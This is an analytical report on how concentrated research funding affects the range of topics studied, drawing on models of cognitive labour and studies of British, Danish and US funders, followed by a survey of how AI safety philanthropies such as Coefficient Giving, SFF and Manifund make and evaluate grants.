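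About 750 responses suggested capping dollars instead. A dollar cap would fit the evidence better, since most of the studies measure money rather than the number of grants. It would still need exceptions for expensive work such as clinical trials. It would also have to count money from other funders. Otherwise, a Howard Hughes investigator with about $1 million a year could still receive as much from NIH as a researcher with no other support.

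## How concentrated funding affects the range of topics studied

Capping each researcher's funding spreads money among more people, but they may all still study the same thing. To judge whether that is a problem, a funder needs some idea of how a field should divide its effort among rival approaches and whether scientists would divide it that way on their own.

### Dividing effort between two methods

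In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all agree that the X-ray method is more likely to work, so they all use it. If it fails, nobody finds the structure.

In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

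p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the first method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 50 chemists, p is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for guesswork, and k is 0.1. The best split puts about 28 people on X-rays and 22 on guesswork, which gives an 83 percent chance of success. If all 50 use X-rays, the chance is 60 percent. The last 22 people add 27 percentage points by trying guesswork but only about 3 by joining the X-ray method, which already has plenty of people.

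Selfish chemists can come close to this ideal. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to make the discovery, a method becomes less attractive as more chemists choose it. In this example, 36 chemists settle on X-rays and 14 on guesswork, which gives them an 81 percent chance of success.

The prize works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considered methods whose returns rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Suppose each method needs ten people to reach its full chance of success. With all 50 chemists on X-rays, each has a 1.2 percent chance of the prize. One who leaves to try guesswork alone has a 0.84 percent chance, so nobody leaves. But if five leave together, each has a 3 percent chance. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads could solve the problem by switching methods with their whole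 group. A funder could do the same by making several grants for a neglected approach at once.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, objected to the assumption that each chemist knows how many colleagues use each method and how promising the methods are. In their simulations, 500 scientists chose between an easier and a harder project, but each could see only colleagues within a certain distance. When they could see about 37 percent of the community, most chose the easier project, although a better division would have put more people on the harder one. When they could see less than about an eighth of the community, nobody chose the harder project.

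This happened because the simulated scientists ignored everyone they couldn't see, so the easier project seemed to have far fewer people working on it than it did. Real scientists would assume that there were others they couldn't see, but Muldoon and Weisberg reply that they would probably guess the number badly, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar problems and rarely know how large their field is. A funder could correct some of these mistakes by publishing a searchable list of its grants.

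Wrong beliefs about difficulty caused smaller errors, and the direction of those errors depended on the size of the community. In a community of 500 scientists, too many chose the easier project, while in a community of 50, about 17 percent ended up on the harder project when they should have been on the easier one. A small field therefore may not make the same mistakes as a large one.

### Agreeing too soon

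Scientists also learn from one another's results, which can make a whole field give up on a good idea at once. Zollman (2007) simulated this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In his model, each scientist uses whichever of two options seems better and updates that opinion after seeing the results. If everyone abandons the better option, nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds.

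Suppose an old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and a new one for 60 percent. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients and give it up if it works for fewer than half. If they see only their own results, each has a 17 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in ten million. If they pool their results and decide together, the chance that they all give up is 1.7 percent. Pooling makes each doctor much less likely to give up the better treatment at first, but it also makes it more likely that all of them do, leaving nobody to discover the mistake.

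Zollman found that communities whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right answer.

*What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) reports that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found the effect only on hard problems, where the better option is difficult to recognize. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works. If the theory leads to a medical treatment, patients get that treatment later.

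The standard historical example is also doubtful. In the usual account, researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, and Marshall and Warren revived it decades later. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021) examined the medical literature and concluded that researchers had lost interest in the idea before Palmer's study. Palmer's misleading result may therefore explain much less of the delay than philosophers assumed.

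### Central selection against lotteries

Neither model includes a funder. Shahar Avin added one in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. The simulation treats possible projects as points on a landscape, where height represents a project's value. Researchers move towards higher ground near their current work. A central funder decides who can continue, either by drawing lots or by choosing the best proposals that reviewers can assess. Reviewers can assess only projects close to work already done.

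On large landscapes, lotteries did significantly better than peer review because reviewers kept funding the hills they could see, while a lottery let some researchers explore far enough to find new ones. Lotteries lost this advantage on small landscapes, where reviewers could see more of the possibilities.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that reviewers can't judge unfamiliar work. If they could judge it even roughly, lotteries would help less. In most real lotteries, reviewers also screen the proposals first, so their inability to judge unfamiliar work still has some effect.

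Landscape models have also drawn broader criticism. In Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's earlier model, scientists who deliberately avoided other people's approaches were especially good at making discoveries. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argued that seeking novelty isn't necessarily the best strategy, and that the earlier model had not established a reason to divide labor. In many different models, a field benefits from keeping several approaches alive for a while. Advice about how many to keep, or for how long, depends on assumptions that a funder can't check.

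### Where British and Danish money goes

In *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, Madsen (2021) examined whether money that goes to few people also goes to few topics. The study describes its data as about 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders, although its tables list 59,820. Madsen matched about 42,000 of these grants to publications and used the publications to sort the grants into topics.

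The best-funded quarter of narrow topics received 79 percent of Danish funding and 76 percent of British funding. The best-funded researchers also tended to work on the best-funded topics. In Britain, more than 80 percent of the best-funded 5 percent of researchers worked on a topic in the top 5 percent by funding, compared with 22 percent of the least-funded 5 percent of researchers.

Part of the apparent link between concentrating money on a few people and a narrower range of topics is automatic, because a researcher's own grant counts towards their topic's total. Suppose a funder gives 100 researchers £100,000 each and then picks one at random to receive another £10 million. That person's topic will almost certainly become the best-funded one, even though the funder paid no attention to topics. This could be a serious problem in the British data, which have only 3.6 researchers for every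 narrow topic (though many researchers work on several). Leaving out each researcher's own grants when ranking the topics would show how much of the link remains.

Other explanations are possible. Some topics need expensive equipment, so everyone who works on them has large grants. Good researchers may choose promising topics, and funders may like the researchers and the topics for the same reasons. Madsen says the data can't establish whether concentrating funding on fewer people causes it to concentrate on fewer topics, and suspects that each reinforces the other.

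Madsen also compared private and public funders, but only in Denmark. The table shows how closely their rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Level of detail | Correlation between private and public funding ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Disciplines, classified by the papers cited | 0.77 |
| Broad topics | 0.67 |
| Narrow topics | 0.53 |

Private and public funders favored similar disciplines but agreed much less about narrow topics. A correlation of 0.53 means that one ranking accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. Even this may overstate the agreement, because the Danish records don't show which papers came from which grant. Madsen instead assigned each grant all the papers its holder published over the next few years. If a biologist used public money to study cancer and private money to study diabetes, both grants would appear to support the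 same mixture of topics.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, comes closer to showing that dominance keeps people out of a field. The economists identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared their subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

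After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published about 8 percent more. Newcomers to the subfield wrote many of the additional papers, which drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Within about five years, the newcomers' papers had made up for the drop in the collaborators' output.

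Few of the stars were in a position to block rivals directly when they died, for example by editing a journal or sitting on an NIH review committee. The researchers think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a dominant figure in the star's own subfield. But fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over journals or grants, or where researchers were closely connected.

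This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of well-funded and poorly funded topics, because the timing of an early death has little to do with how promising a subfield is. But the study measures the effect of losing a person, not of moving money, and a living star whose grants were halved would still be there to discourage challengers. The study does suggest that giving outsiders money may not be enough if the star's allies review their proposals.

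### The cost of moving researchers to new topics

If too many people work on one topic, a funder can offer them money to change. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated the cost of this using NIH's targeted calls for research on particular subjects. Scientists were more likely to apply if the subject was close to their previous work, but larger awards could attract scientists whose work was less related. By comparing the two effects, Myers estimated that it would take a lot of extra money to compensate scientists for even a small change of direction.

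Myers also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose better output may have more than covered the additional cost. But some of those scientists would have done good work on other topics, and those fields lose that work.

*The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Hill and colleagues, measured how often papers are highly cited when researchers move to new topics. Across millions of papers, those closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4 percent chance of ranking in the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 2.2 percent for those furthest away. Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers who moved because of outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and again found a substantial penalty.

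A move can be worthwhile for the field even if it earns the researcher fewer citations. Under the best split in the first example based on Kitcher's model, each of the 22 people on guesswork has about a 1.2 percent chance of the prize, compared with 2 percent for each person on X-rays, but those 22 are more useful to the field than they would be on X-rays. Likewise, a mediocre paper on a question that nobody else is studying may be worth more than a good one on a question that many people are studying. But the penalty for moving gives researchers a strong reason to stay on their current topics.

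*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared holders of targeted and open grants among 10,475 British researchers. Those with targeted grants changed topics more during the grant, but both groups tended to return to their old interests afterwards. An earlier version of the study, in Madsen's dissertation, scored how similar each researcher's topics were to their pre-grant work, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.50 during a targeted grant and 0.58 during an open one, then rose to 0.67 and 0.68 after the grants ended. Targeted grants also didn't make individual researchers' work more varied.

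A funder that wants lasting change may do better to recruit people who haven't specialized yet. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* argues similarly for planning training and recruitment, because established scientists are hard to move between methods. Training takes years, so recruiting this way suits a lasting gap better than an emergency.

### Whether more funders bring more variety

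Suppose each of ten funders has a 20 percent chance of supporting an unusual idea. The chance that at least one supports it is 89 percent if they decide independently, but only 20 percent if they all make the same decision.

Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, argue that philanthropy adds this kind of variety in the United States. They estimate that it provided $21.5 billion for research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2021, about 42 percent of what the federal government spent on research at those institutions. They think donors are more willing than the government to fund projects with a low chance of success. For example, federal officials worried that scientists knew too little about microbes inside buildings, and a foundation paid to develop that field of research. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute decided to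 cap federal money at a quarter of its revenue so that it would stay focused on riskier projects.

The evidence for greater risk tolerance comes mostly from examples and more than thirty interviews. Many of the interviewees run universities or foundations, so they know how the funding works but have reason to speak well of it. Conn used to lead the Kavli Foundation, which the paper discusses favorably. Conn and colleagues didn't compare the riskiness of donor-funded and federally funded projects.

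They also found that philanthropy didn't change the balance between fields, since about two-thirds of both federal and philanthropic money went to biomedicine and related subjects. Donors could still be supporting different ideas within biomedicine, which these broad categories wouldn't show. But Conn and colleagues report that donors often manage risk by choosing highly regarded researchers, and that institutions use gifts to develop ideas until the ideas can win federal grants. Both practices could direct private money to the people and topics that public agencies already favor.

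*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024), by Louis Shekhtman, Alexander Gates and Albert-László Barabási, used American tax records to study nearly a million grants. It found that donors favored local institutions and tended to keep supporting an institution once they had started. This can protect an unfashionable laboratory from changes in public priorities, but it also makes it harder for new institutions to get started. The records mostly show which institution received the money, so a donor who funded a different topic at the same institution every year could appear not to have changed.

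Funders may also copy one another. In *Science Bubbles* (2014), David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks compare fashions in research funding to bubbles in financial markets. A grant makes a topic look promising, which attracts researchers and more grants, and soon funding reflects the topic's popularity more than the evidence for it. The danger is real, but a surge in funding doesn't prove there is a bubble, because many funders may enter a field together after an important discovery. A scientific bubble could also last longer than a financial one, because research topics have no market price that falls when investors lose confidence.

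Researchers could test whether funders copy one another by finding cases where one funder entered a topic for reasons unrelated to the topic's promise, such as a bequest to study a disease that the donor's relative had. If other funders then entered that topic more often than they entered similar ones, they were probably copying, unless the first grants had already produced results worth following.

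### One dominant funder or many similar ones

A field can lack variety because one funder provides most of the money or because many funders favor the same topics. Danish medical research shows signs of both. *Funding concentration leads to knowledge gaps in Danish biomedical Research* (Andersen and Madsen, 2021) found that diabetes and metabolism received more funding than was proportionate to the harm they cause. Andersen and Madsen linked this to the country's largest private funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a company that makes diabetes drugs. They considered alcohol misuse and liver disease underfunded.

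*Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) puts more weight on similarities among funders. It suggests that Denmark's 15 main funders had overlapping priorities, all emphasized excellence and didn't coordinate. This can narrow a field even if no funder wants that. In interviews for *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022), biomedical researchers in Copenhagen described considerable pressure to adapt their work to what funders wanted. Even those at well-funded centers acknowledged that they had benefited from working in favored areas as well as from merit. Only ten researchers were interviewed, too few to show how many changed topics as a result.

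The usual measures of concentration don't distinguish between the two problems. Suppose one field has a funder with 70 percent of the money and three with 10 percent each, and all four judge ideas independently. Another field has ten equal funders that rely on the same few advisers. By the diversity index described earlier, the first field has the equivalent of 1.9 equal funders and the second has ten. But if each funder has a 20 percent chance of liking an unusual idea, the idea has a 59 percent chance of being liked by at least one funder in the first field and only 20 percent in the second.

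The first field has other weaknesses. An idea that only a small funder likes may never get enough money for an expensive experiment. Researchers may avoid criticizing the dominant funder's favorite theory. If that funder leaves, the field loses 70 percent of its money at once. More funders would help, and so would dividing the dominant funder's budget among several people who can each make grants without the others' agreement.

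In the second field, an eleventh funder with the same advisers would add money but no variety. The existing funders would do better to use different reviewers and criteria from one another. They could still share which projects they had funded, since Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations suggest that people crowd into the same work when they can't see what others are doing. But each funder should judge a proposal before hearing whether another has rejected it.

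## How AI safety grants are made and what their results show

AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers didn't intend. Their work includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and research on laws and institutions.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists 13 philanthropic funders and intermediaries. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. The diversity index described earlier rises from the equivalent of 1.8 equal funders to 3.0. These totals are rough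 because they count some money twice, when funders give through one another, and leave out most spending by governments and AI companies. The 2026 total also assumes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 percent.

AI companies pay for safety research by their own staff and for some outside work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 projects received more than $5 million from the fund. The fund now seems to be winding down. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and NSF offer universities awards of about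 $1.5 million for a year's work through the AI Forge program.

Much more money may become available for AI safety. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, though nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving for all causes.

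### Staff decisions at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, describes three routes to a grant. Staff can respond to a proposal, renew an earlier grant, or identify a gap in the field and recruit someone to start an organization that fills it. They have shifted towards recruiting founders because they received no good applications for many of the gaps they saw. Recruiting founders takes much more staff time per dollar granted, so Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff.

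Until recently, calls for proposals were a larger part of Coefficient's work. In 2025, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, and applicants began with a 300-word summary (Open Philanthropy, 2025). By November 2026, its two remaining calls covered training, events and other ways of building the field. It also runs Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new organizations.

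Individual staff members at Coefficient Giving have a lot of discretion. According to the organization's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member investigating it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

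Researchers whom the staff don't know have fewer ways to get funding. In Manifund's table, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Coefficient accepts proposals in response to its calls and one of its teams takes general applications. EA Funds argues that open applications turn up projects that no funder would have thought to request. That is compatible with Coefficient's experience, since an open call can produce surprising ideas without filling the gaps a funder cares about most.

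In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged the danger of its own dominance. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting such work. It also noted that its main donors choose not to fund some promising projects, and that conservative policy groups, for example, might be a poor fit.

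### Several evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. It asks part-time "recommenders", many of whom work in the field, to evaluate applications. They estimate how much good the first dollars to an applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit per dollar would fall as the applicant received more. For example, a recommender might value one laboratory's first $100,000 at 9 points per dollar and its next $100,000 at 5. If the recommender values a second laboratory's first $100,000 at 7, the first laboratory should get $100,000, and then the second should get $100,000 before the first gets any more.

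The funder states in a similar way how much to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates different ways of dividing the money, and the funder can adjust the result. Recommenders discuss applications but don't have to agree.

In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.3 million and shows how much each group contributed. Only nine grants drew money from all three groups, and 33 drew money from just one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, received $1.56 million from the Freedom group and $46,000 from the Main group, which had twice as many members. A group that gave an applicant nothing may have expected another group to fund it. Still, an applicant evidently didn't need broad support, so the process works somewhat like a golden ticket, which lets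 one reviewer get a proposal funded, except that each group has a budget to divide.

The 2026 round went less smoothly. Applications closed on April 22, and SFF published its recommendations more than five months later, on September 30. SFF had predicted $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom group, which recommended $31 million. SFF's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said the process had caused delays and "created confusion and uncertainty", and that SFF had not processed some grants its evaluators recommended. SFF now asks a panel of outside organizations for non-binding opinions on disputed proposals.

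### Quick grants with a later check

SFF also makes Speculation Grants for applicants who can't wait. SFF (2025) describes about 40 "Speculators" with a combined budget of roughly $20 million. Each can recommend a grant alone, sometimes within a week. Applicants also need one of these grants to be guaranteed an evaluation in the main round, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

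The main round's recommenders later judge each quick grant, and SFF adjusts the Speculator's budget:

new budget = old budget − grant + (later valuation × multiplier)

In SFF's example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later value the grant at $33,000 and the multiplier is 3, so the Speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000. With that multiplier, the budget would shrink only if the recommenders valued the grant at less than about $16,700.

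This gives people with good judgment more money to allocate, if the recommenders' opinions are a good guide to a grant's value. But the recommenders give those opinions within months, before most research has produced results, so a Speculator who wants a larger budget has reason to predict their tastes. NSF's pilot similarly rewarded reviewers for agreeing with one another. SFF does let Speculators fund projects that the recommenders are unlikely to value, if they accept a smaller budget later.

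In 2025, seven organizations had already received more in quick grants than the recommenders thought they should get in total. The excess totaled $590,000, compared with about $6.7 million in quick grants paid to recommended organizations. Any quick grants to applicants who then received no recommendation would add to the excess.

### Regrantors and part-time experts

Manifund lets one person decide each grant. Manifund (2025) describes its regrantors as experts in AI safety who each receive a budget of at least $100,000, usually for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. They can approach people who haven't applied, and the money can arrive less than a week after a recommendation. Manifund checks that each grant is legal and fits its mission, and publishes the reasons for it. It mostly avoids choosing existing grantmakers as regrantors, because they can already direct money elsewhere.

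The Future Fund ran an earlier regranting program until November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange its money came from, collapsed. Unlike that program, Manifund lets anyone donate to a regrantor's budget, so it doesn't depend on one donor.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research or running organizations. Starting in 2017, it made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In *Closing the LTFF* (August 2026), the fund's outgoing lead argues that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field. The lead also found that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund, and gradually became less willing to consider them. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has chosen a full-time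 team, which it hopes will answer applicants faster and more reliably.

Some of the LTFF's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new platform based on SFF's process. Evaluators rank projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were more conventional. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised answers within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. It disbanded the team behind the program in May 2024.

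The table gives stated or reported decision times. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now also makes grants, comes closest to Fast Grants for COVID-19, with an application that takes about 15 minutes.

| Program | Time to a decision | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient's calls | Within three months | Two open |
| SFF main round | More than five months in 2026 | Main round finished |
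| SFF Speculation Grants | From one week | Open |
| Lightcone Commons | About two months planned for the first round | Open |
| Manifund regrants | Days, once a regrantor is interested | Open |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Five days on average | Open |
| Transformative AI Fund | Six to eight weeks, currently longer | Open |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Not applicable | Closed in August 2026 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Four weeks promised | Ended |

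### Different funders, familiar judges

These funders are less independent than their different procedures make them look. Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators by November 2026, and five of them were on the list of Speculators that SFF published in 2025. Of the other ten, one led the LTFF, one leads its successor and one has been a Manifund regrantor. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also provided 46 percent of the money in SFF's 2026 main round.

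Overlap is hard to avoid in a small field because few people know the subject well enough to judge proposals. It also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the differences between SFF's groups show. But if several of these evaluators distrust a researcher, that may hurt many of the researcher's applications.

The funders disagree about how much investigation a grant needs. A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post, who had evaluated applications for SFF, asked why Coefficient was short of grantmakers when SFF's part-timers could sensibly distribute millions after a month or two. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that recruiting founders takes far longer than judging applications. The grantmaker also knew of private information that cast doubt on some of SFF's choices. Coefficient and SFF could settle part of this disagreement by comparing how their grantees turned out, but neither has published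 such a comparison.

### What happened to past grants

The most useful retrospective is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers only 23 grants. Sempere looked up what the recipients had produced about two years later.

| Grade | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
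| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) met or exceeded expectations. Sempere gives the success rate as 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to those grants' 41 percent share of the money. If all six unclear grants succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74 percent. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the evaluation is least informative about the larger grants.

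Sempere worked alone, mostly from brief internet searches, and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Missing information didn't always mean failure, since some grantees had work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even the clearer cases required guesswork. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected, but didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

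Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better, which fits a cautious strategy of funding proven applicants. Sempere also suggested that the mixed results might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The grades aren't enough to tell whether it was, because they don't include how likely each project seemed to succeed beforehand or what rejected applicants achieved. They also can't be used to test EA Funds' expectation that a few great successes will make up for many grants that achieve little, because a count of successes doesn't measure how valuable the best grants were.

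Reviews by the funders themselves are weaker. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates a roughly tenfold return on the $335,000 that its regrantors gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The estimate relies on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026. It doesn't measure whether Apollo reduced risk, and Manifund acknowledges that Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) claims more modestly that another group, Timaeus, could start months earlier because regrantors funded it first.

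Coefficient lists MATS, a research training program, among its successes. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but many of them presumably wanted such jobs before they applied. Comparing that rate with the rate for applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show what the training adds.

Staff changes make a fund's track record less useful to donors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) concludes that its evaluation of the LTFF can't be used to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

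None of the selection procedures described above includes a lottery or a randomized comparison, and none of the retrospectives follows rejected applicants. A recent competition could provide a comparison group. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round with three reviewers and mostly public applications. The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6 percent, although reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects got no money from the round, and someone could check in a few years how many went ahead anyway.

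Winners might still do better because the reviewers preferred them. Choosing the winners by lottery from the 91 would have avoided this problem. But with 33 winners and 58 losers, an effect would have to be fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations, for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

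## Which findings apply to AI safety funding

Nearly all the evidence on how funding affects research comes from biomedicine and other established sciences, so AI safety funders have to judge which findings also apply to their field.

### A test for borrowed findings

Development economists face the same problem when a government asks whether a program that worked abroad would work at home. *The Generalizability Puzzle*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how J-PAL, a research center at MIT, answered such a question from Rwanda. In Kenya, a short video and some statistics had taught schoolchildren that older men were more likely to have HIV, and teenage girls' pregnancies with older men fell by more than 60 percent. J-PAL thought the program had probably worked because the girls hadn't known older men were riskier. But a two-week survey found that most Rwandan teenagers already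 knew. They also greatly overestimated how many men had HIV, so accurate figures might have made them less careful. J-PAL suggested exploring other approaches.

A funder can test whether a finding about grants applies to AI safety by asking what mechanism produced it, whether that mechanism exists in AI safety, and whether the differences between the fields make the mechanism stronger or weaker. Long awards, for example, seem to encourage exploration because a researcher with a secure income can recover from an early failure. They will do little to encourage exploration by someone whose job is about to end anyway.

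### How AI safety differs from established sciences

AI safety is a small field, so reviewers often know the applicants. They may know things about a researcher that aren't in the application, but this familiarity also makes it hard to review anonymously or avoid favoritism. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous regrantor says they prefer people who have already done good work over people with good applications. The regrantor is willing to fund friends and collaborators, but not romantic partners.

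A rejection also matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, because there are few other funders to try. Lewars (2026) points out in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that if the main funder drops a grantee, often no other funder could take over most of the budget. Lewars has sat in meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, would think of a plan. NIH dominates its field too, but many of the biologists it rejects still have a university post. Few people at AI safety nonprofits have tenure, and a grant may be an independent researcher's entire income.

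On the other hand, many AI safety projects are cheap to try. A researcher with an AI coding agent and a modest computing budget can often test an idea within weeks, while a biologist may need animals, equipment and a year. Experiments on the largest models are an exception, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget more for computing.

AI safety funders want to make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can observe that directly. Biomedical studies can at least count citations, patents and new drugs. AI safety funders also disagree about what counts as success and which research helps. The anonymous regrantor thinks funding interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, is mostly harmful because it could make models more capable before anyone can make them safe. The regrantor also thinks tests of dangerous abilities, which Coefficient and others have funded,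 get far too much money.

Coefficient thinks AI could transform society within the next few years, though it is unsure. It argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that it becomes too late for a project to help, a six-month delay reduces the project's expected value by about 11 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent in the earlier calculation with an ordinary discount rate. A funder that expects slower AI progress should care much less about delays.

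AI tools are also making proposals easier to write. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, 60 percent more than the year before, and expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI is probably one reason for the increase. SFF had about 200 proposals to evaluate in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025.

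### Cautious panels and individual judgment

Biomedical panels seem to penalize risk partly because they average scores and look for proposals that everyone can accept. Few AI safety funders decide this way, so this effect is weaker in AI safety. But AI safety applicants are probably cautious too, because when one funder provides most of the money, they have good reason to propose what it already likes.

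AI writing tools may push proposals toward the kind of work agencies already fund. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to NIH and NSF from two large American universities, and both agencies' public awards. Among abstracts by the same researcher, those with more signs of AI writing proposed work closer to what the agency had recently funded. For NSF awards, the gap in similarity between heavy and light AI use was about 5 percentile points. At NIH, heavy use was also associated with a 4-point higher chance of funding. Wording alone doesn't explain the similarity, because abstracts from 2021 were about as distinctive after a model had rewritten them. But researchers may use AI more for their conventional ideas, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference.

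New donors could be cautious too. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that people who get rich from AI companies will by default give to safe, easily understood projects, or to conservative intermediaries that all make the same mistakes. The anonymous regrantor thinks this is already happening, and that the best cheap projects go unfunded while prestigious ones receive huge sums.

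But an unfunded project doesn't prove that funders are cautious. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker gives more ordinary reasons why an organization that Coefficient likes might still need money. The organization may want other donors, it may be good but not good enough, or Coefficient's staff may not have had time to look at it again. Some funders also seek out risky projects. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that hopes to profit from a few successes. Its team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety, when other funders were skeptical.

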